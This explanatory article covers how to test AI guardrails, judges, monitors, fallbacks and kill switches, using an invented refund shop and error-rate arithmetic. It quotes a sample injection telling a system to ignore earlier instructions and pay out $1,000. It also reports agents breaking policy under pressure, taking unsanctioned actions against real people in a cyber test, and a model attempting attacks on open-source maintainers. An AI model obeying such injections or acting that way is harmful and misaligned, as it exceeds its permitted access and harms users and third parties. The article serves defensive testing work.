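# Testing the safety controls of AI systems: guardrails, judges, fallbacks and kill switches

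## What is there to test besides the quality of the answers?

An AI system also has safety controls to test. These are the software, and often the staff, that a company puts around a language model to prevent, detect or stop harm. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. A guardrail filters what goes into the model or comes out of it. A judge grades answers after the model has produced them, and a monitor tracks the running system and raises alerts. A fallback takes over when the normal process fails, and a kill switch stops the system. Any of these controls can fail while the answers stay good, so each needs its own test.

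The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes this arrangement from the side of the deployer, the organisation that runs a model for its users. A deployer can inspect inputs for signs of attack, filter outputs, or watch the model's written-out reasoning for harmful plans. If it finds a problem, it can log it, alter or remove the content, flag the activity, trigger a failsafe or shut the system down. Output quality is how well the system does the work that users came for, measured on ordinary requests, and none of these steps does that work.

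### One request through a refund assistant

Suppose, for example, that an invented online shop has an AI assistant that handles refund requests by chat. The assistant is an agent, meaning its model chooses steps and uses tools as well as writing text. A tool is software that the model can call; this assistant has one for looking up orders and another for paying refunds. The set-up resembles a refund agent in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for companies that build such systems.

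A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The message first goes through the input guardrail. OpenAI's diagram shows an attack at this point, a message telling the system to ignore all earlier instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. Small language models check whether the message is relevant and safe, a moderation service looks for hateful or violent content, and simple rules limit its length and block banned terms. The kettle message passes, but a message that fails goes no further, and its sender gets a short reply inviting them to try again.

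The model then looks up the order, compares the complaint with the shop's refund policy, and drafts a reply to the customer. If a refund is due, it also drafts a call to the payment tool with the order number and amount filled in, but no money has moved yet.

Next comes the output guardrail, which in this shop inspects both the reply and the payment call before either takes effect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording and checking what agents do, lists what such a check can cover:

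- whether the agent has permission to use the tool
- whether the user really asked for the action
- whether the details of the call are well formed
- whether sensitive details come from a trusted source
- whether the action breaks a policy

In the kettle example, the guardrail might check that the refund goes to the account in the shop's records, whatever account number appears in the chat. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) pairs test scenarios for tool-using agents with a guardrail design. Its guardrail can pass a call, block it, or return corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, with the full history attached.

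In the refund assistant the payment always waits for the guardrail's verdict, but some systems are designed differently. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs the agent and its guardrails in parallel to save time, and stops the run if a guardrail trips. *Guardrails and human review*, part of the toolkit's documentation, recommends letting the guardrail finish first where starting the agent would be too costly or too risky. It also warns that in a chain of agents, input guardrails cover only the first agent and output guardrails only the one that gives the final answer. A check on payments therefore belongs next to the payment tool. Microsoft's documentation for its own agent platform lists four places where a guardrail can act: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output.

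While the request runs, the monitor follows the whole sequence of lookups, drafts, blocks and payments. It can detect patterns that no single draft shows, such as a fifth refund to the same customer within an hour. It alerts an employee but does not block or change the traffic.

If the guardrail blocks the draft or the model gives no answer, the request moves to the shop's fallback, a queue for human staff. Other systems fall back on a second model, a fixed reply or a safe stop. OpenAI advises handing over to a human after repeated failures and before high-risk actions, such as large refunds. To decide which actions are high-risk, it suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

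Finally, the shop has a kill switch, which lets an authorised employee, or a program with the same authority, halt one request, the agent, a customer's account or the whole model. It isn't used in the kettle example, but is there in case the assistant starts paying out refunds that it should refuse.

### The shop's numbers

The shop receives 10,000 requests a day, and each leads to one draft action. One draft in 1,000 is unsafe because it would pay a refund against the shop's policy or disclose another customer's data. The output guardrail has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are hypothetical and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

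The miss rate is the share of truly bad cases that a control lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. Researchers usually write "false negative rate" and "false positive rate", as do Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, for models that classify answers as safe or unsafe. The two rates have different denominators. The shop's 5% applies to 10 unsafe drafts a day and its 1% to 9,990 harmless ones, which gives the following average day:

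| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless drafts | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

One unsafe draft therefore takes effect every two days on average. About 100 customers a day go to the human queue even though nothing was wrong with the draft.

These rates usually depend on a threshold. Many guardrails compute a score for each case, such as an estimate of how likely it is to be harmful, and block every case that scores above a set value. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also blocks more harmless ones. The shop's 5% and 1% apply to one threshold setting, and any other setting would produce a different pair of rates. Microsoft lets its customers choose from a few settings for categories such as hate and violence. The "low" setting flags content of low severity and above, while "high" flags only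 the most severe content. A system can also have two thresholds. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on the site of the software company Splunk, suggests sending cases that score between roughly 0.15 and 0.85 to human reviewers.

### Guardrail, judge and monitor

Guardrails, judges and monitors all sort good behaviour from bad, often using the same technology. They differ in when they run and in what happens after a verdict.

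A guardrail checks live traffic and can block it, so it has to work quickly. The guide *AI Evals* gives a typical limit of a few milliseconds and recommends simple checks for clear-cut failures, such as leaked personal data. Bhavsar allows 50 to 200 milliseconds, enough for a small language model. A judge grades answers that already exist, so it can take longer and assess qualities that simple rules cannot capture, such as factual correctness. Its grades go into a test report or a decision about whether to release a new version. A mistake by the shop's guardrail affects a customer at once, while a mistake by its judge may lead the shop to release a worse assistant, believing it is better.

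A monitor runs alongside live traffic, as a guardrail does, but it only raises alerts. LangWatch's *Guardrails Overview*, documentation from a vendor of testing tools, likewise distinguishes guardrails, which act on a result, from monitors, which only measure and alert. Usage varies, though. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats monitoring during a run as one part of "runtime guardrails", and *AI Evals* uses "evaluator" for a wider class of checks that includes judges. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to its role, and it is safer to check whether the product can block and when it runs.

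One model can fill all three roles. Eiras and colleagues note that safety judges underpin both offline testing and online guardrails. Grafana, a maker of monitoring software, builds its live guards from the same types of evaluator it uses to grade traffic, including language-model judges. A guard runs while the request waits and returns "allow" or "deny". The refund shop could also use a single model to check drafts during the day, grade a sample of old conversations before a release, and monitor whole runs for suspicious patterns. The model would see different material and have a different amount of time in each role, so its error rates could differ too. Before moving an evaluator into the live path, *AI Evals* recommends asking whether it is fast and cheap enough, and whether a false alarm or a miss would do more harm. Sharing one model also risks a common-cause failure, in which one cause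 disables several safety controls at once.

### Controls that spend most of their time waiting

A demand is an occasion when a safety control has to act. The shop's guardrail faces about ten demands a day, one for each unsafe draft, while the kill switch may face none for years.

Engineers of industrial safety systems have long treated systems that rarely have to act as a separate category. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines low-demand mode as having to perform a safety function no more than once a year. It expresses the reliability of such systems as the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when it is needed. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a dangerous failure in a low-demand system may stay hidden for some time and creates no hazard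 until the system is needed, whereas a failure in a system in constant use can lead directly to a hazardous event.

A hidden fault of this kind is called a latent failure. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines the term for aircraft as a failure that is not apparent to the flight crew or maintenance personnel. For an AI system, it is a fault in a safety control that stays invisible until the control has to act. Suppose the only employee authorized to use the shop's kill switch moves to another team and her access rights lapse. Refunds go out as before, and nothing in daily business reveals the fault. The fault can also lie in something the control depends on. HSE counts everything that a safety function requires, including utilities such as power, as part of the safety system. By the same reasoning, the human queue includes the ticket software and enough staff on shift.

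Designers should decide in advance what happens when a control breaks. A control that fails open lets traffic through while it is broken, and one that fails closed stops it. If the shop's guardrail crashes and fails open, all ten unsafe drafts a day take effect, instead of the usual one every two days. If it fails closed, all 10,000 drafts a day go to the human queue, which normally receives about 110 from the guardrail. Bhavsar recommends basing the choice on the type of check, so that a filter that removes personal data fails closed, while one that adjusts the tone of a reply can fail open. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed when the reviewer of a sensitive action times out or becomes unavailable.

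### Three questions and what a pass means

*Does the system do its task?* This is the question of output quality. *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. A test might check whether the agent picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before confirming it to the customer. The refund shop would run its assistant on a sample of ordinary requests and compare each result with what a well-informed employee would have done. The assistant passes if the share of correct results reaches a level the shop set beforehand. The pass applies only to the tested version of the assistant and to requests like those in the sample.

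*Do guardrails, judges and monitors catch what they should?* Testing this requires cases whose right verdict is already known. For a judge, those verdicts usually come from people who have graded the same answers. In a seeded test, the tester feeds known bad cases to a control and counts how many it catches, and includes harmless cases to measure how often it raises a false alarm. The control passes if its miss rate and false-alarm rate both stay below limits fixed in advance. Both rates are needed because a guardrail that blocked every draft would have a miss rate of zero. A monitor must also meet a time limit, because an alert about a run of wrong refunds helps only if it arrives while an employee can still act on it.

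*Do the fallback and the shutdown work when the shop needs them?* To find out, the tester has to cause errors, delays or outages deliberately, which is called fault injection. The shop might cut the connection to the model, or crash the guardrail, and watch where the requests go. The fallback passes if customers still get a correct and safe answer within an acceptable time, at the volume a real outage would bring. The main measure for the kill switch is the time from the first harmful action until no further action takes effect, including the time someone needs to notice the harm and decide to act. The kill switch does not pass if it stops the chat window but refunds that the assistant has already ordered are still on their way to the bank.

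## Why does a good quality score not show that the safety controls work?

Suppose the refund shop tests its assistant on 500 ordinary requests before a release. The assistant handles nearly all of them well, and no unsafe draft takes effect. This is very little evidence that the guardrail works, because there were almost no unsafe drafts for it to block.

Harm becomes visible only if the model produces an unsafe draft and the guardrail then misses it. Roughly:

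visible harm per request = rate of unsafe drafts × miss rate

For the shop, the rate of visible harm is 1 in 1,000 times 5%, or 1 in 20,000 requests. A guardrail that is switched off misses everything, so the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. That is twenty times worse, but still rare enough for a test of 500 requests to miss. The chance of seeing no harm in 500 requests is (1 − 1/20,000)^500, or about 97.5%, with a working guardrail and (1 − 1/1,000)^500, or about 61%, with the guardrail off. If the shop's managers initially put the chance of the guardrail being off at 10%, a clean test should lower their estimate only to about 6.5%.

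The average quality score does not reveal the fault either, and may even improve. If the shop counts a request as a success only when the assistant completes it alone, switching off the guardrail ends its false alarms and raises the score by about one percentage point. The number of blocks is a better clue, since a working guardrail should block about five harmless drafts in 500 requests. But those blocks show only that the guardrail is running, and it could still miss every unsafe draft.

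The shop learns far more from a seeded test, which feeds 200 unsafe drafts straight to the guardrail. A working guardrail blocks about 190, and one that is off blocks none. It no longer matters that unsafe drafts are rare, because the tester supplies them.

### How much can 500 clean results prove?

When a test of n independent trials shows no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

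Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They advise a surgeon who has had no complications in a series of operations to consider the whole range of possible complication rates, from zero to the upper limit, rather than assume the technique is safe.

For the shop's 500 clean requests, the upper bound on the rate of visible harm is 3/500, or 6 in 1,000. Even with no guardrail, the assistant causes visible harm in only 1 request in 1,000, so the test cannot rule out that the guardrail has failed. The shop would need 3,000 clean requests to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and 60,000 to lower it to 1 in 20,000, the true rate with a working guardrail. But a system with that rate produces an average of three harmful results in 60,000 requests, and has only about a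 5% chance of producing none.

Matching the seeded test takes even more traffic. The shop would need about 200,000 requests, or twenty days of business, for 200 unsafe drafts to arise by themselves. The guardrail would block about 190 of them, along with some 2,000 harmless drafts. To find the ten misses, someone would have to read all of the nearly 198,000 drafts that went through.

Serious failures can be about as rare in real systems. Socket, a security company, reports in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that a simulation of OpenAI's flagship model recorded 34 flags in the more serious categories across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test of 500 tasks would produce no such flag about 73% of the time. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence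 of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes the rule of three, arguing that analysts should use everything they know about a risk and that basing later decisions on a cautious upper bound can backfire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic, as would happen if the shop multiplied an upper bound on unsafe drafts by an upper bound on the miss rate. The shop should therefore read 6 in 1,000 as the highest rate its test can't exclude, because it is a poor estimate of how much harm to expect.

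### How a model and its guardrail hide each other's faults

As in the 500-request test, a broken guardrail can go unnoticed when the model rarely produces unsafe drafts. A working guardrail can also make it hard to notice that the model has got worse. Suppose an update makes the shop's model produce unsafe drafts ten times as often, at a rate of one in 100. The table gives the results for both versions of the model, with the guardrail on and off.

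| Unsafe drafts | Guardrail | Harmful results per day | Chance that 500 requests show no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | working | 0.5 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | off | 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | working | 5 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | off | 100 | 0.7% |

A test of 500 ordinary requests will probably miss either fault alone. It reliably detects a problem only when the model has got worse and the guardrail is also off, and by then the shop has 100 harmful results a day. A shop that relies on clean test results could first accept the worse model, because the guardrail hides the decline, and later lose the guardrail.

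The shop can avoid this problem by measuring the guardrail and the model separately. Seeded cases test the guardrail regardless of what the model does. To test the model, the shop can run a copy of the system that cannot pay out money and count the unsafe drafts before they reach the guardrail.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the underlying capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute switched off the model's filters against cyber misuse to do this. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and the agents had live internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which shows why such an environment needs to be sealed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and the other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol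 with its filters off.

### The Therac-25

A well-known case of masking is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

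An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its software. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. It also reused some of the Therac-20's software, which contained an undiscovered fault. If an operator typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it quickly, one part of the program could register the change while another kept the old settings.

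This fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner report that fuses and breakers on a machine at the University of Chicago tripped as often as three times a week when new students began using it, and then not for months. The protective circuits stopped the beam each time, so no patient received an overdose, and nobody recognised the software fault until after the Therac-25 accidents, when a physicist there made the connection. A good guardrail can hide a bad model in the same way, leaving the record of its blocks as the only visible sign of the problem.

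A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident, in March 1986. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an accident give an upper bound on the accident risk of about 0.6% per patient. That bound assumes that later treatments resemble earlier ones, but the operator had become faster at typing with practice, and fast editing triggered the fault. The patient in the accident was prescribed 180 rads and received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, according to later simulations.

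AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. The hospital's physicist checked the calibration and found it satisfactory. The machine went back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave another patient an overdose. Both patients died. A calibration check resembles a test of output quality because it shows whether the machine delivers the right dose in normal use. The physicist and the operator found the fault by repeating the fast editing until they could produce the error at will.

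AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one coding error, because complex software will always contain another. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs. They also quote a physicist who reported that many users already tested the interlocks separately when they installed a machine.

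The Therac-20's interlocks did not depend on the software they were protecting against, an advantage that many AI guardrails lack. A guardrail built on the same language model as the assistant may share its weaknesses. Medical and industrial machines have also moved away from independent safety controls. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson looks back after thirty years and observes that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them.

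### Do better systems have better safety controls?

Recent tests suggest only a weak link between how capable a system is and how well it is protected, so a good quality score is probably weak evidence, even indirectly, that the safety controls work.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) studied agents much like the refund assistant. They started from τ-bench, a quality test in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow company policy. To find out which tasks could lead to a policy breach at all, they ran an agent that ignored the policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. Only 20 of the 50 airline tasks qualified. To get 30 suitable retail cases, they had to add a rule that the agent must authenticate customers.

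On the 20 airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 42.5% of runs when the simulated customer simply asked for it. The figure rose to 70% when the customer planned ways around the policy, for instance by falsely claiming to have bought insurance. Nakash and colleagues also had to change the scoring, because an agent that calls the wrong tool fails a quality test but has not necessarily broken a rule. The models are now old and the agents had no separate guardrail, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting finding is that most of the airline tasks in a respectable quality test could not reveal a policy breach.

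A much larger experiment compared capability with resistance to attack. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people took part in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers then ran 4,700 of the strongest attacks against 19 models.

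The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the models' resistance to attacks from the contest with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found no proportional gain in its resistance. Overall, more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable.

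The contest measured how well the agents themselves resisted, so it is only indirect evidence about separate guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours to break those of another system released six months later.

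Tests of guardrails themselves show that even a good guardrail score may not carry over to another setting:

- *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of attacks that planted instructions in material an agent reads. It wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless cases both times, 9% and 10%. The planted attacks were few, between 5 and 14 in each of four task areas.
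- *OSGuard* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer. DeAction, a guardrail running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a reported accuracy of 84% on an earlier benchmark and reached 58% on this one. On explicitly unsafe actions it scored 35.2%, while the same Claude model with a plain prompt scored 57.1%.
- *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guardrail models. Qwen3Guard-8B was right in 85.3% of all cases but in only 33.8% of those with newly written prompts. Two other guardrails sometimes wrote the harmful text themselves when they should have been classifying it.

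A more capable model can, however, make a better guardrail. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models and found that, within a family, those built on a larger language model consistently detected more unsafe content. This finding concerns the model inside the guardrail, not the assistant it protects. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists planted instructions much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to take destructive actions in simulated workplaces. But Socket reports that in a UK AI Security Institute simulation, Astra attempted attacks on the maintainers of open-source software.

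*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid capability gains. Much more accurate models still gave inconsistent results from run to run. Capability and safety are therefore related, but too weakly for the shop to infer its guardrail's miss rate from its assistant's quality score.

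### Three kinds of test

The shop needs different inputs for its three questions, and it has to read the results differently.

| | Output quality | Guardrails, judges and monitors | Fallback and kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | typical requests, in realistic proportions | seeded bad cases and near misses | deliberate errors, outages and stop orders |
| Measures | average score, share of correct results | miss rate and false-alarm rate | time taken, and whether every action stopped or every customer was served |
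| Pass mark | average above a set level | both error rates below set limits | safe and complete result within the time limit, in every drill |

Typical requests are the right way to test output quality because the shop wants to know how well the system will serve most customers. Some errors are tolerable, and *AI Evals* warns that if a product passes 100% of its tests, the tests are probably too easy, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative.

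The harmless cases in a guardrail test should include near misses, which closely resemble bad cases. If the shop's refund period is 30 days, a refund on day 31 is a bad case and one on day 30 is a near miss. Without near misses, a guardrail that also blocks valid refunds near the deadline would seem excellent. *AI Evals* recommends giving every rule-based check examples that should pass and examples that should fail. The margin of error for each error rate depends on the number of cases.

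An average is a poor measure for fallbacks and kill switches. It leaves out a shutdown that never finishes, because there is no finishing time to count, and a single refund issued after the stop command would barely change the average.

The shop should also keep the three results separate, even though separate tests can miss faults that arise only when the parts interact. If it combined 10,000 correctly handled requests with the 200 seeded cases, the overall score would be 99.9% with a working guardrail and still 98% with one that failed every seeded case.

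## How do you measure what a guardrail catches and what it blocks by mistake?

Running a seeded test on the refund shop's guardrail takes minutes. Most of the work is building the set of drafts with known verdicts, because any mistake in the set distorts the result.

### Turn the policy into rules

Suppose the shop's policy tells staff to refuse "unreasonable" refund requests. Two employees may disagree about a kettle that comes back after 33 days, and then nobody can say whether the guardrail was right to block the refund. The shop should first rewrite the policy as rules that anyone can check against the draft and the order record:

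- The customer asked for the refund within 30 days of delivery.
- The refund is no larger than the price the customer paid.
- The money goes to the account in the shop's records.
- The reply contains no personal data about any other customer.

The rules also have to cover exceptions. If a manager can approve a late refund as a favour, the approval has to appear in the order record, or the guardrail will block a payment the shop wants to make.

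Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* test set from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and human resources. They used a language model to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from the documents. They argue that most earlier test sets use categories that each organisation made up for itself, and that the same category can mean different things in different fields. For example, a privacy violation on a social network has little in common with one in a human resources department.

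### Collect bad cases, near misses and ordinary traffic

The guardrail's log contains only the unsafe drafts that it caught, so a test built from the log alone would give a miss rate close to zero. The shop can add incidents that customers or accountants reported, and it can create more bad test cases by changing the date, amount, account number or address in real drafts.

A team can create near misses by making the smallest change that turns a bad draft into a permitted one. Kang and colleagues built a test set of more than 100,000 cases from such pairs. They had language models write examples that broke a given rule, then rewrite each one to comply while keeping the same topic.

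In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 guardrails harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The share that a guardrail correctly let through ranged from 27.9% to 98.0%. The guardrail that let through the most, the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma, also had the second-lowest average score on test sets that mixed safe and unsafe content. It seems to have passed so many harmless prompts because it rarely flagged anything.

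The shop also needs a random sample of ordinary drafts. Near misses are harder to judge, so testing only on them would overstate how many customers the shop inconveniences. It should report the false-alarm rates for the two groups separately.

### Have two people label every case

Two employees label each draft without seeing the guardrail's verdict or each other's answer. A third person settles disagreements. If many disagreements concern the same rule, the shop should rewrite it.

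Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two employees each mark half of a set as unsafe and agree on 95% of the cases. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.9. In ordinary traffic, each might mark only 1% of drafts as unsafe. Chance alone would then give about 98% agreement, so if they agree on 99% of drafts, kappa is only about 0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that its annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on its 145 new prompts.

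When a guardrail misses few unsafe drafts, a few wrong labels can greatly inflate its measured miss rate. If four of the shop's 200 "unsafe" drafts are harmless and the guardrail correctly lets them through, the test counts them as misses. If the test records ten misses in total, 40% of the measured miss rate comes from labeling errors.

Language models often label large test sets. *TRACE* had three models label 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer, and took the majority vote. Each model also had to quote the passage that justified its label, and humans stepped in when no model in the majority gave a quotation that occurred in the text. This makes a large test practical, but if the three models share a blind spot, some of the labels will be wrong, and a guardrail with the same blind spot will be scored as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

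### Set the threshold on one set and report on another

The shop should choose the guardrail's threshold using one batch of labelled cases and keep the 200 seeded drafts for the final test. If it tries twenty thresholds on those 200 drafts and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, ranks each model by its best score across all thresholds on the test set. A company that has to choose its threshold in advance will usually get a lower score.

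The two batches must not contain copies of the same case. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a test of a guardrail that compares new prompts with a bank of stored examples. The researchers removed every test prompt that matched a stored one exactly or shared its first 200 characters. The shop should likewise put all drafts based on the same order into the same batch.

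Even a clean split can give too favourable a result if both halves come from the same source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect for a classifier of malicious prompts, using the AUC. This is the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.997 on new prompts from the same datasets as the training data, but 0.912 when the researchers held out a whole dataset. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000 because the classifier had partly learned to recognise the datasets.

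A guardrail may also have been trained on cases from a public test set, a problem called leakage. *GuardNet* reports that one detector, protectai-v2, scored 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another set. Leakage may not explain all of the difference, since the second set may test a different task from the one the detector was built for.

In the comparison of ten guardrails, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts but only 33.8% on newly written ones, and leakage may also explain that drop. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. There were only 145 new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, but a 57-point drop is far too large to be chance. The new prompts also differed from the public ones in style, so the test can't separate the effect of leakage from that of style. The shop largely avoids leakage by writing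 its own cases and not giving them to the vendor.

### What does 190 out of 200 show?

The shop's guardrail catches 190 of the 200 seeded drafts, so the measured miss rate is 5%. Another 200 drafts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A common formula for the range, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3% to 9%. For the shop's ten unsafe drafts a day, that means anything from one harmful result every four days to nearly one a day. Ten times as many seeded drafts with the same measured rate would narrow the interval to between 4% and 6%.

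The false-alarm rate needs its own interval. If the guardrail blocks 20 of 2,000 harmless drafts, the measured rate is 1% and the interval is about 0.6% to 1.5%, or 65 to 154 customers wrongly blocked a day.

The shop should then break the result down by rule. The following split of the ten misses is invented, but the pattern is common.

| Broken rule | Seeded drafts | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
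|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after the deadline | 80 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 7% |
| Refund larger than the price | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
| Refund to another account | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Another customer's data in the reply | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |

The guardrail misses one in five disclosures of personal data, which the overall figure doesn't show. The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. If data disclosures made up half of the unsafe drafts in live traffic, the same guardrail would miss about 11% of all unsafe drafts. The intervals for individual rules are wide, so a shop that cares most about data disclosures should make most of its seeded cases data disclosures.

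### Why are most blocked drafts harmless?

On an average day, the guardrail blocks about 109 of 10,000 drafts, and only 9 or 10 of them are truly unsafe. This happens because harmless drafts outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, so that 1% of the harmless ones is a much larger number than 95% of the unsafe ones. If u is the share of drafts that are unsafe, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

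u(1 − m) / (u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f)

Researchers call this share precision. For the shop it is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Lowering the miss rate would hardly change it, because the guardrail already catches nearly all of the ten unsafe drafts. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16%. Precision matters to the staff in the human queue, who see more than ten harmless blocked drafts for each unsafe one and may get into the habit of approving every draft.

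Tests with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases hide this effect. On such a test, the shop's guardrail would have a precision of 99%. Many studies report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of unsafe cases caught. With the same error rates, the guardrail would have an F1 score of 97% on the balanced test and 16% on the shop's traffic.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful. The shop's guardrail judges about 99.0% of drafts correctly, but a guardrail that never blocked anything would score about 99.9%. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate do not have this problem, because neither depends on how rare the harm is.

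### What does moving the threshold trade?

The shop could make its guardrail stricter or more lenient. The first and last rows below are further invented settings for the same guardrail.

| Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe drafts let through per day | Harmless drafts blocked per day | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 5% | 0.2 | about 500 | 2% |
| Current | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | about 100 | 9% |
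| Lenient | 15% | 0.2% | 1.5 | about 20 | 30% |

Moving from the lenient to the current setting stops one more unsafe draft a day but sends 80 more harmless drafts to the human queue. Moving from current to strict stops only 0.3 more unsafe drafts a day and sends 400 more harmless ones to the queue, which is about 1,300 needless checks for each extra unsafe draft stopped. The strict setting is worth using only if an unsafe draft would do more harm than those 1,300 checks. A leak of personal data might, but a refund for a cheap kettle on day 31 would not. If the guardrail scores each rule separately, the shop can set a different threshold for each.

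### How do guardrails do on rules for particular fields?

Kang and colleagues ran 19 guardrails on their test set. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores in five of the eight fields.

| Field | Lowest F1 (%) | Highest F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0 | 90.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.8 | 89.1 |
| Law | 0 | 80.2 |
| Education | 0.2 | 80.0 |
| Code generation | 0 | 64.0 |

Even some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look. About half the test cases are unsafe, so a guardrail that blocked everything would catch every unsafe case with a precision of about 50%, giving it an F1 score of about 67%. No guardrail reached 67% in code generation.

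Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero in finance, probably because it looks for general categories such as hate and violence and was not set up to find breaches of financial rules. It may detect those categories well, but a bank that bought it to prevent fraud would get almost no protection. The products may have changed since the test in 2025, but a general score is probably still a poor guide to how a guardrail will handle one company's rules.

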